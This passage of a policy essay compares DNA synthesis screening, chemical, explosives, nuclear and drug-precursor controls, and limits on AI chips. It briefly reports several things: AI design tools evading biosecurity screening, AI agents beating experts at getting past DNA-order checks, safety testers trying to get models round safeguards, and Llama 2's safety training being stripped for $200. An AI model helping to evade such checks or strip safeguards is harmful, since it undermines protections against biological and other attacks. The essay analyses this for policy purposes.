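- It must verify its customers and report orders about which it still has concerns. The operators of the software will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.
- It must keep records for at least eight years.
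- Its benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

NIST will also write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern. It will test suppliers by trying to get past their checks, which is an improvement on relying on their own assurances.

Buyers face penalties too. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. False statements may also fall under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise what their laboratories order.

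The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and reaches full force in October 2027. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the Biden framework would have set a minimum of 200 nucleotides in April 2025 and lowered it to 50 in October 2026. The new policy reaches the same 50-nucleotide minimum a year later.

Its main weakness is that it regulates only people who take federal money. The same article cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That estimate doesn't count would-be attackers who buy DNA with their own savings, and the policy doesn't bind them either. It can protect against them only indirectly, if suppliers that want federally funded customers find it simpler to screen everyone. NTI thinks some suppliers may do this but notes that nothing requires it, and a supplier with only private customers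 has little reason to screen.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in the journal *Science*, reports further criticisms from American researchers who nonetheless welcomed the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that nobody has to screen sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the machine rules cover only new benchtop synthesizers. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but doesn't require it. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly.

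Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, including natural ones that screening can't help with.

### Bills in Congress and rules elsewhere

Only Congress can extend the requirement to the whole American market in a lasting way, because a future president can rewrite NSTM-6. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers, and would give NIST a place to test biosecurity tools. A narrower House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Policy Lenses*.

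Both bills were still pending in mid-November and will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass them. NTI seems to expect them to lapse, since it wants their sponsors to agree on a single bill for early in the next Congress.

| Place | Measure | Who would have to screen | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 | Suppliers that want to sell to federally funded researchers | Issued; full force in October 2027 |
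| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | DNA suppliers generally, with differences between the bills | Pending in committee or chamber |
| California | AB 1864 | DNA suppliers, under state law | Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced it in February 2026 |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
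| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | DNA suppliers, under a new regulator | Stalled |

The European proposal is the strictest of these. Suppliers would have to report suspicious transactions, benchtop machines would need built-in screening, and national authorities would audit companies according to risk. The maximum fine would be 5% of a company's annual global revenue, according to Mehta and Hopkins. The British guidance recommends much the same checks, including on benchtop machines, but carries no penalties. New Zealand's bill has run into trouble because it also deals with genetically modified organisms, which are far more controversial there than DNA screening.

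China has more suppliers than any other country but no national screening requirement. Some of its largest companies, including BGI, belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen. American rules may influence foreign suppliers, because buyers in the United States account for 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide and suppliers that want their business have to meet their conditions. IFP spoke to one German company that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

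### How often does screening fail?

Voluntary screening has had poor results over about two decades. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, less than 10%, have screening that an outsider can identify. The share of orders screened is probably much higher, because many of the largest suppliers screen and some companies may do so without advertising it. But for an attacker who needs only one willing supplier, the number of companies may matter more than their size.

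IGSC members publicly promise to screen orders, but membership does not guarantee that a supplier will stop a dangerous order either. In a purchase test that Zakaria and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped genetic material from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus to a customer who should not have received it. Membership made almost no difference in this test, as 12 of the 13 IGSC members and 24 of the 25 other companies shipped the material.

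IFP acknowledges that a 2025 study of this kind drew heated arguments about its methods. IFP says that several unpublished tests, including one its own writers worked on, support the general conclusion that screening is inadequate. The testers kept the results private to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but means that outsiders have to trust them. The IFP writers also ordered a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome, and the supplier shipped it without asking any questions.

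A 2025 study in *Science* showed that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening software did not recognise. Developers have since updated the software, though later tests found that some updated products still performed better than others. The altered proteins might not have worked. When researchers made a few harmless proteins that AI had altered in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function.

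The AI problem will probably grow, since design tools are improving and AI agents have already beaten the median expert at getting past checks on DNA orders in the ABC-Bench tests. For now it matters less than the gaps found in the purchase tests. As IFP points out, someone who can order from a company that doesn't screen doesn't need AI to evade detection.

No one is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, which makes the benefits of screening hard to measure and could lead suppliers to think the danger is small. A company that skips the checks saves money while everyone else bears the risk, so its choice is weak evidence of whether the checks are worth having.

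### What it costs

Checking the sequence costs very little, and some of the software is free. Checking the customer costs more because somebody has to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for establishing that customers have a legitimate purpose.

IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost 14.04 dollars per customer, while a reviewer with AI cost 1.18 dollars and was at least as accurate. The first figure sounds very different from £0.95 but may be compatible with it. If only the 5% of orders that raise a flag need a full check, a check at 14.04 dollars adds an average of

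$$0.05 \times 14.04 \approx 0.70\ \text{dollars}$$

to each order. Gene-length orders typically cost between 70 and 210 dollars, so this is 1% of the price at most. Even a full human check of every customer on every order would add between 7% and 20%, and a shared credential that several suppliers accept would avoid most of the repetition.

British estimates put the benefit of compulsory screening at £3.50 for every £1 spent, with a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years, which implies a cost of about £60 million a year. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits depend on how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would prevent, which nobody knows. If the risk is much lower than the analysts assumed, screening could cost more than it saves, though the loss would be small by the standards of national policy.

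### Can incomplete screening work?

ChinaTalk argues that a single poorly regulated supplier can defeat screening for everyone. IFP calls this a misreading. It worked with biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a model in which a buyer chooses a supplier, may be refused, and may then give up, attract police attention or try another supplier.

A simplified version shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen, *e* the chance that a supplier that screens stops a dangerous order, and *s* the chance that a refusal ends the attempt, because the buyer gives up or the police step in. The buyer picks suppliers at random and keeps trying. Their chance *P* of eventually getting the DNA is the chance of succeeding at the first attempt, plus the chance of being refused, carrying on and succeeding later:

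$$P=(1-ce)+ce(1-s)P \quad\Rightarrow\quad P=\frac{1-ce}{1-ce(1-s)}$$

With invented values of 90% for *e* and 50% for *s*, the results are:

| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance that the buyer gets the DNA |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves little, while raising it from 80% to 100% cuts the buyer's chance by more than half. In IFP's fuller model, too, patchy screening gives almost no protection, and the gains become substantial once more than 50–60% of suppliers take part. IFP set a target of 80%, but fewer than one supplier in ten visibly screens today.

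Refusals also need consequences. If *s* is zero, so that a refused buyer can keep trying indefinitely, the formula gives a 100% chance of success at any level of coverage where some orders get through. If *s* is 90%, the chance at 80% coverage falls from 44% to 30%. Much of the benefit of screening therefore depends on reporting and record-keeping, and would be lost under a law that made suppliers refuse orders without telling anyone.

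The model fails if buyers know which suppliers don't screen, because they would go straight to one of those, and ChinaTalk would be right. IFP accepts this, so it wants governments to avoid publishing lists of companies that screen. That conflicts with NSTM-6, because federally funded researchers have to know which suppliers are certified. A law covering every supplier in a country would reduce the conflict, since buyers there could assume that any supplier might check.

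IFP supports its case with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where it was introduced, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison gives some reason to think screening would deter misuse, but less reason to think low coverage would be enough, because IFP's own model finds almost no benefit from DNA screening at such low levels. Car thieves had to guess which cars were protected, and a stolen car with a transmitter could lead the police to the rest of a gang's operation. In contrast, a DNA buyer whose order is refused learns that the seller screens orders, and takes little risk if the police don't follow up.

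### Carlson's objection

Rob Carlson, a physicist and investor known for charting the falling cost of DNA synthesis, has long argued that restricting synthesis pushes people who find the official route slow or expensive to go around it. Some turn to suppliers that ask fewer questions and others make their own DNA, so the authorities know less about who is making what. He has compared this to methamphetamine. When the United States restricted the ingredients, many small laboratories closed, but Mexican traffickers took over more of the trade.

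Zakaria and colleagues note that DNA suppliers with little or no screening can offer lower prices and faster delivery, which may attract customers whose orders other suppliers would question. Honest researchers might also turn to these suppliers if screening elsewhere wrongly flagged an order and delayed their work for weeks.

Supporters of screening answer that legitimate customers still get their orders, usually without noticing the check, so they have little reason to turn to an illicit supplier. Unlike drug users, nearly all DNA buyers can get what they want legally, for around a hundred dollars. A clandestine supplier would also struggle to match the quality of commercial gene-length DNA. If every supplier has to screen, those that do it properly no longer lose business to those that don't, which is one reason several suppliers asked for a law.

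This answer is convincing as long as the checks stay quick and cheap. It would be much less convincing if a licence took months, or if the list were so broad that it flagged a large part of ordinary biology. It is also weaker for benchtop synthesizers, because a laboratory that wants to avoid delays can buy one, and a second-hand machine may have no screening at all. If these machines become able to make whole genes reliably, Carlson's warning about losing sight of who makes what will be harder to dismiss.

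## What have controls on chemicals, explosives and nuclear material achieved?

Economists have been able to test something close to Carlson's comparison with methamphetamine because the United States has cut off the drug's ingredients several times and recorded what followed. Nobody can test most controls on weapon materials this way, since attacks are too rare to provide enough data. But those controls are decades older than DNA screening, and their history shows what a government can restrict without seriously harming lawful trade.

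### Four regimes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, blister agents and other substances with very few peaceful uses. The chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 have more uses, and industry often makes those in Schedule 3 in large quantities. Companies report their activities to their government, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and OPCW inspectors visit some of the sites. Producers of unlisted organic chemicals must also report if they make more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

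British figures suggest the burden is light. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), about 350 organisations supply information each year. Eleven received licences in 2025 to make, keep or use Schedule 1 chemicals for medicine or research. The OPCW carried out five inspections in Britain that year, three of them at producers of unlisted chemicals. Sixty-six such producers had filed declarations, so visiting each of them once at that pace would take 22 years.

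The system relies heavily on governments telling the truth, and telling it on time. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 76 countries met the deadline for their 2024 declarations and another 25 filed late. Kuwait's arrived a year late. (The convention has 193 members, but many of the others may have nothing to declare.)

Syria is the worst case. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but over the next 11 years the OPCW found numerous gaps and inconsistencies in its declarations, according to the OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026). After the Assad government fell, inspectors could visit undeclared sites. In August 2025, former weapons experts told them about one location, which held items that may count as undeclared chemical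 weapons (OPCW, 2026).

The lists also change slowly. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule. The following year, member states amended the schedules for the first time since 1997, adding three families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1 (OPCW, *Declarations Handbook 2013*, 2022). The convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including Novichok, so the omission meant only that nobody had to declare it.

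Several governments founded the Australia Group in 1985 to coordinate export controls, after Iraq had used foreign ingredients to make chemical weapons for its war against Iran. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, count 43 members, including most Western allies. The members keep common lists of chemical ingredients, pathogens, toxins and equipment such as fermenters and some DNA synthesis machines. Each member licenses its own exporters and tells the others about refusals, so that a buyer can't simply try the next country. The group has no inspectors, and China and Russia aren't members. Its controls also don't cover sales within a country.

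The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) restricts the sale of explosives precursors, the ingredients of home-made explosives. Many of these ingredients are also in products for cleaning, gardening or hairdressing. The regulation bars the general public from buying the most dangerous ones above set concentrations, though countries may issue licences for some of them. Businesses and farmers can still buy them, but sellers must check who the customer is and how they intend to use the product. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours, and sellers and business users must report thefts and large losses within the same period.

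Nuclear controls combine inspections with export lists. Under the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. The IAEA does this much as an auditor checks a warehouse. If a plant starts the year with stock *B*, receives *R*, ships *S* and ends with a measured stock *E*, the amount unaccounted for is

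$$U = B + R - S - E$$

A hypothetical plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 120 and ships 90, so it should have 530 at the end of the year, but it counts 529. Cameras and seals help inspectors decide whether a kilogram is missing or the scales were slightly off. Measurement errors matter more in large plants, because a 1% error in a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year is 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs.

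The Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 participating governments, keeps two export control lists. One contains nuclear material and equipment made specially for nuclear use, which members sell only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards. The other contains dual-use goods such as certain machine tools.

| Regime | What is listed | Who is checked | How compliance is verified | Burden on lawful trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
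| Chemical Weapons Convention | Three schedules, plus large-scale production of many other chemicals | Producers and some users and traders | Declarations and inspections | Light for most companies; licences for Schedule 1 |
| Australia Group | Chemical ingredients, pathogens, toxins and equipment | Foreign buyers | National export licensing, no inspections | Paperwork and delays for exporters, mostly outside the group |
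| EU explosives regulation | Ingredients of home-made explosives | Retail and business customers | Sellers' checks and reports, national enforcement | Some products unavailable to the public; checks for businesses |
| Nuclear safeguards and supplier lists | Nuclear material, specialised equipment and some dual-use goods | Governments, plant operators and importers | Accounts, cameras, seals and inspections | Heavy for each site, but there are few sites |

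### When the United States cut off methamphetamine ingredients

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that seem to have provided more than half of the ingredients for illegal methamphetamine. A recent law let the agency revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used the closures as a natural experiment, comparing prices, purity, hospital records, drug tests and arrests before and after. The disruption was so large and sudden that other causes are unlikely to explain an abrupt change at the same moment.

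The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50% and admissions for drug treatment by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Felony methamphetamine arrests fell by half, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The price was back to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions and arrests came close to theirs within 18 months. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then rose in a straight line for 18 months, the closures prevented

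$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 18 = 4.5$$

months' worth of normal admissions. That is a rough figure, but it gives an idea of the benefit from what was probably one of the largest disruptions of a drug market in any rich country in decades.

The closures worked as well as they did because meth's main ingredients, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, are hard to make. *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, a Correctional News summary of an investigation by *The Oregonian*, reports that they require a complex industrial process and that only nine factories in the world made them. But meth makers kept finding new ways to get them. A 1988 US law regulated the bulk powder, so they switched to tablets. Congress tightened the rules on tablets in 1993 and on other products in 1996, but it exempted blister packs, and small laboratories began to buy ordinary cold medicine. Nvidia responded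 to the first chip controls in a similar way, with the A800 chip.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted sales of these cold medicines. Most limited purchases and required identification, and many required shops to keep a logbook. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that had already adopted such laws with states that had not yet adopted them. This design is stronger than a national before-and-after comparison because a nationwide change in the drug market would affect both groups.

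Laws requiring people to show identification when buying some cold medicines reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by an estimated 36% and domestic production by about 25%. Neither the quality-adjusted price nor consumption changed noticeably, judging consumption by drug tests at workplaces and in hospitals. Users apparently bought methamphetamine from elsewhere, and the DEA saw imports from Mexico rise at about the same time. The laws still did some good, because home laboratories poison their surroundings and sometimes the people living in them, but they also inconvenienced millions of people with colds.

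Carlson was therefore largely right about the cold-medicine laws. The 1995 closures are more encouraging for supporters of controls, though most of their effect was gone in a year and a half. Regulators also have to keep adding ingredients to their lists. In 2026, the European Commission brought nine more drug precursors under EU control, according to the EU's drugs agency (EUDA, 2026).

The implications for weapons are less clear. Traffickers serve customers who pay every week, so they have the money and the motive to find another supplier. Someone planning a single attack usually has neither a smuggling network nor years of practice, so a supplier's refusal might end the attempt. But halving the supply of a drug prevents a lot of harm, while halving the supply of a weapon's ingredients may not, because a terrorist needs only one batch. Controls that raise prices or cause delays may not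 matter much to a patient attacker, unless the police use the time to catch them.

### Explosives and chemical plants

There is little evidence on how well the explosives rules work. The EU first restricted the public's access to ingredients for explosives in September 2014, and a stricter regulation has applied since February 2021. The European Commission names five attacks with home-made explosives that took place under the first regulation, in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019. The regulation did not stop these attackers, but nobody knows how many others it deterred. The Commission's evaluation of the first regulation found significant challenges, according to a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2018), and lawmakers replaced the regulation.

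The stricter regulation required the Commission to evaluate it by 2 February 2026 (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2019/1148*, 2019), but the Commission does not seem to have published an evaluation. Comparing the number of bombings before and after 2021 would not be enough to show whether the regulation worked, because the number of people trying to build bombs also changed.

The United States has let a control on chemical plants lapse. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required companies with large quantities of dangerous chemicals to report them and protect their sites. The programme also checked workers' and visitors' names against the government's terrorist watchlist. It covered about 3,300 high-risk facilities, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*. The House of Representatives voted 409 to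 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to its burden and its overlap with other programmes, and it expired in July 2023. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that it had not been renewed by November 2026.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, can no longer inspect the plants or make them follow their security plans. CISA's *Industry Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Resources* offers voluntary help instead.

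The evidence for the programme's effectiveness is weaker than CISA claimed three months after the lapse, when it called that effectiveness "not up for debate" in an opinion article. CISA had been checking about 300 new names a day, or roughly 110,000 a year. Williams Mullen's *EPA Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Lapse* (2024), a law firm's note, reports that vetting identified more than ten people with possible ties to terrorism over the life of the vetting programme. It also credits the programme with improving security at the sites by nearly 60%, but this figure measures defences, which may or may not have prevented an attack.

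The programme had also been very slow to start. A congressman complained at a hearing that its staff had not approved any of more than 4,000 security plans by the end of 2011 (The Washington Times, 2012). There seems to have been no terrorist attack using chemicals from an American plant since the programme lapsed, but such attacks were so rare before then that three years without one is little evidence either way.

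### A cost to AI safety testing

Controls on physical items often extend to information about them, and these information controls can hinder people trying to prevent misuse of AI. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, two of them former US State Department lawyers, argue that export rules on biology are having this effect.

Before AI companies release a model, they test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers ask it to design pathogen sequences, write laboratory procedures and get round safeguards. Some of these prompts and the model's answers may be controlled information. Many of the best testers are foreign, and under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. An American who discusses such a test with a British colleague in the same office may therefore need an export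 licence. Bloomfield and colleagues say that a licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks.

Two sets of rules apply:

- The Commerce Department's rules cover information about producing listed pathogens and toxins. They let companies share some of it with nationals of Australia Group countries without a licence.
- The State Department's rules cover information about biological agents modified for military use. They require permission for almost any foreigner, including nationals of close allies.

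Published information is exempt from both, as it is for software, but the exemption does not cover confidential test results. A separate Commerce Department rule forbids Americans anywhere to support the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this rule should not apply to an honest safety test, but they worry that researchers will avoid useful tests because no official has confirmed that.

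A company could respond by using only American testers or by testing less, and either would make it more likely that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed. The concern is plausible, and OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 that export controls hindered safety testing. But OpenAI has an interest in lighter regulation, and Bloomfield and colleagues do not identify any test that a company cancelled or cut short. The exemption for Australia Group countries also removes part of the problem, since many of the foreign experts they have in mind come from Canada, Britain and the EU.

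They also see a benefit in the rules. A developer might be responsible for an illegal export if its released model gave controlled information to a foreign user, which is a good reason to test the model before release. They therefore want to keep the controls and add clear guidance, faster decisions and a narrow exemption for approved testers who screen their staff and keep records. These changes would have few drawbacks, since the burden they describe comes mostly from rules that officials wrote before anyone needed to test AI models for knowledge of biological weapons such as anthrax.

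### Why nuclear material is the easiest case

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Neither is sold to the public, and producing them takes reactors, reprocessing plants or enrichment plants, which are expensive and hard to hide for long. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb, so few civilian buyers need highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can also detect microscopic traces of nuclear material on equipment, sometimes years after someone handled it.

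The results of nuclear controls look good. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and no terrorist group is known to have built one. Safeguards don't fully explain this, because many countries had allies to protect them or didn't want the weapons.

Even controls on nuclear material, the easiest case, have had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors checked the material it had declared, which led the IAEA to seek broader access in the 1990s. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of companies in several countries. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Radiation detectors at ports can also miss small, well-shielded amounts of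 highly enriched uranium.

Common chemicals are harder to control. Chlorine is used to disinfect drinking water and to make plastics and medicines, and industry produces tens of millions of tonnes a year. It is also poisonous. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and listing it would give inspectors more paperwork from water companies than they could handle. A government can limit how much of such a chemical an unknown buyer may purchase and ask companies to report thefts, but it can't keep the chemical away from everyone who might misuse it.

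### Where AI chips fit

| Item | Makers | Lawful users | Ease of detection | Harmful by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Few plants, mostly under state control | Some reactors and research centres | Good for production, poor for small shielded amounts | Yes |
| Schedule 1 chemicals | Few licensed laboratories | Few, mainly in research, medicine and defence | Needs inspection or sampling | Yes |
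| Common chemicals | Thousands of companies | Millions of businesses and households | Poor | Some are; others need processing |
| AI chips in large clusters | Very few companies | Cloud and AI companies, governments, large laboratories | Good | No |
| Single GPUs | The same few companies | Many millions, including gamers | Poor | No |

As with nuclear material, few companies make advanced AI chips, and a handful design and manufacture nearly all of them. The United States was able to disrupt the methamphetamine trade because the trade depended on only nine factories, and the advanced chip industry is at least as concentrated.

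Large GPU clusters are easier to detect than small ones because they use more electricity. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. That is about as much as a small city uses, and no one can hide it from an electricity company. Sixteen use about 11 kilowatts, roughly the same as a powerful electric shower. A cluster of 758, the size at which the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres begins to apply, needs about 530 kilowatts, as much as a large office building can use. Unlike plutonium, chips don't emit anything that identifies them, and a smuggler can carry several in a suitcase.

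The number of lawful users also depends on where the limit is set. Only a few companies need 100,000 AI chips, and checking them would be no harder than inspecting the chemical plants that already file declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A limit at that scale would work like the convention's 200-tonne threshold, which exempts small producers. A restriction on single GPUs would be more like the cold-medicine laws. It would mean checking millions of ordinary buyers, and people intent on misuse would have many other ways to get the same thing.

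The last column shows the biggest difference between AI chips and the other items. A stolen nerve agent is dangerous whoever holds it, but a stolen H100 can't hurt anyone until somebody runs a harmful program on it. People can also misuse a chip without possessing it, by using it over the internet, which they can't do with plutonium. The hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 used chips in somebody else's data centre. A complete record of where the world's chips were would have located that data centre, but it would not have shown which of its customers were hacking.

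## Do GPU restrictions fall on the wrong people?

GPU sellers have very little evidence of which customers intend misuse. Nearly all of them are gamers, scientists, film studios and companies that mean no harm. The few who do mean harm can use hardware that many of the others own, so the choice of chip doesn't reveal a buyer's intentions. A restriction broad enough to stop the misusers will therefore also affect many harmless buyers, and narrowing it to exempt those buyers will probably let the misusers through.

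Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the point about intention in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), using phishing as an example. An attacker might use AI to find a large company's employees on social media, then to write each of them a personal email that tricks them into giving away a password. The request to write a persuasive email doesn't show the model whether it is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker's own software connects the steps. They conclude that the main defences belong where the attack arrives, such as email filters and browser warnings. For biological weapons, they favour checks at the point where people buy materials. They were writing about safeguards inside AI models, but the argument applies even more strongly to chips, since a company that runs a model can at least read what the user typed.

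The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds an argument about fairness. It calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that the intervention acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. More extraordinary interventions need stronger justification. This standard is reasonable, but it favours physical controls less clearly than the paper suggests. DNA screening also acts before any harm and falls mostly on innocent researchers, and the American version came from the White House instead of Congress. It needs less justification than a cap on GPUs mainly because it burdens each customer so little.

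Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that legitimate businesses mostly follow rules, but someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to be deterred by a fine. To keep AI tools away from that person, he says, a government would have to remove open models and scientific datasets from the internet, which would take something like China's Great Firewall. He would rather control exports of DNA synthesis machines and make data centres check their customers. He explicitly postpones discussing computing hardware, so his essay supports physical controls but offers little argument against restrictions on chips. The customer checks he wants at data centres are one of the milder ways to govern compute.

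Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, discusses chips more directly in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to people who want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely, partly by tracking advanced chips. Toner distinguishes policies about the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at the time, from policies about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. Preventing misuse means withholding a fixed capability, which keeps getting cheaper, while the frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Because soil naturally contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

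Toner would treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which governments can bring in DNA screening, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies and others improve their security. She supports modest delays to lengthen this buffer, but admits that it could still be too short if AI advances very fast. She also suspects that some advocates of strict limits are mostly worried about AI takeover, and talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, similarly expects AI security to end up more like fraud prevention than arms control.

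Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, two of the best-known advocates of governing compute, accept part of this objection. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which they wrote with Bernardi, Mukobi and others, concedes that limiting the spread of AI impedes beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. It recommends adaptation as a complement to such limits.

### How little computing a misuser needs

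A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training. For every token the model reads or writes, the chip uses each parameter about once, in one multiplication and one addition. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about

$$2 \times 70 \times 10^{9} = 1.4 \times 10^{11}\ \text{FLOP per token}$$

A million tokens, or roughly the text of eight novels, take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. (Long conversations need somewhat more.) Compared with a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, that is tiny:

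$$\frac{10^{25}}{1.4 \times 10^{17}} \approx 7 \times 10^{7}$$

The training run takes about 70 million times as much computation. At 30% of its peak 16-bit speed, one H100 could do the arithmetic for a million tokens in about eight minutes, and an RTX 4090 gaming card could do it in about 24. A limit on chips can make large training runs impossible while still leaving a misuser with far more computation than they need. Any limit on arithmetic strict enough to stop a million-token project would also stop people from playing modern video games.

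For one person with one machine, though, memory is usually a tighter constraint than arithmetic. To write a token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it can't start on the next token until it has finished the last. People often store models with four bits per parameter instead of 16, at some cost in quality, which shrinks 70 billion parameters to 35 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second but holds only 24, so the owner would have to split the model between two cards that take turns. Together they could write at most

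$$\frac{1{,}000}{35} \approx 29\ \text{tokens per second}$$

At that speed, a million tokens take almost ten hours. A data centre generates many more tokens per chip because it can read the parameters once and use them for many customers at the same time.

Ten hours is a nuisance, but it would hardly deter someone planning a mass killing. But the calculation shows that total processing performance, the main measure in US export rules, is a poor guide to how useful a chip is to a lone user, because the measure counts only arithmetic.

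Many of the best open-weight models are also much larger than 70 billion parameters. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. It therefore needs less arithmetic per token than the 70-billion-parameter model, but it needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, even at four bits per parameter. Eight H100s, the most that Yudkowsky and Soares would allow someone to own without monitoring, have 640 gigabytes, which is enough to run it.

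Hacking can take much more computation than asking for advice. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its cyber tests, and the two gaming cards would need about 40 days to generate that many in sequence. A tight limit on chips might therefore slow down someone who wants to attack many organisations at once from their own hardware, but they could avoid the limit by renting hardware instead.

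Changing a model can be cheap too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. It also notes that DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Ball gives the example of CodonBERT, a model for designing mRNA sequences, whose developers used four GPUs costing a total of $15,000 to $20,000. He estimates that renting the same computing power would have cost about $1,000. AlphaFold and CodonBERT serve ordinary research, but a harmful biological model of similar size would fall far below any threshold meant for large language models.

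### Counting the harmless

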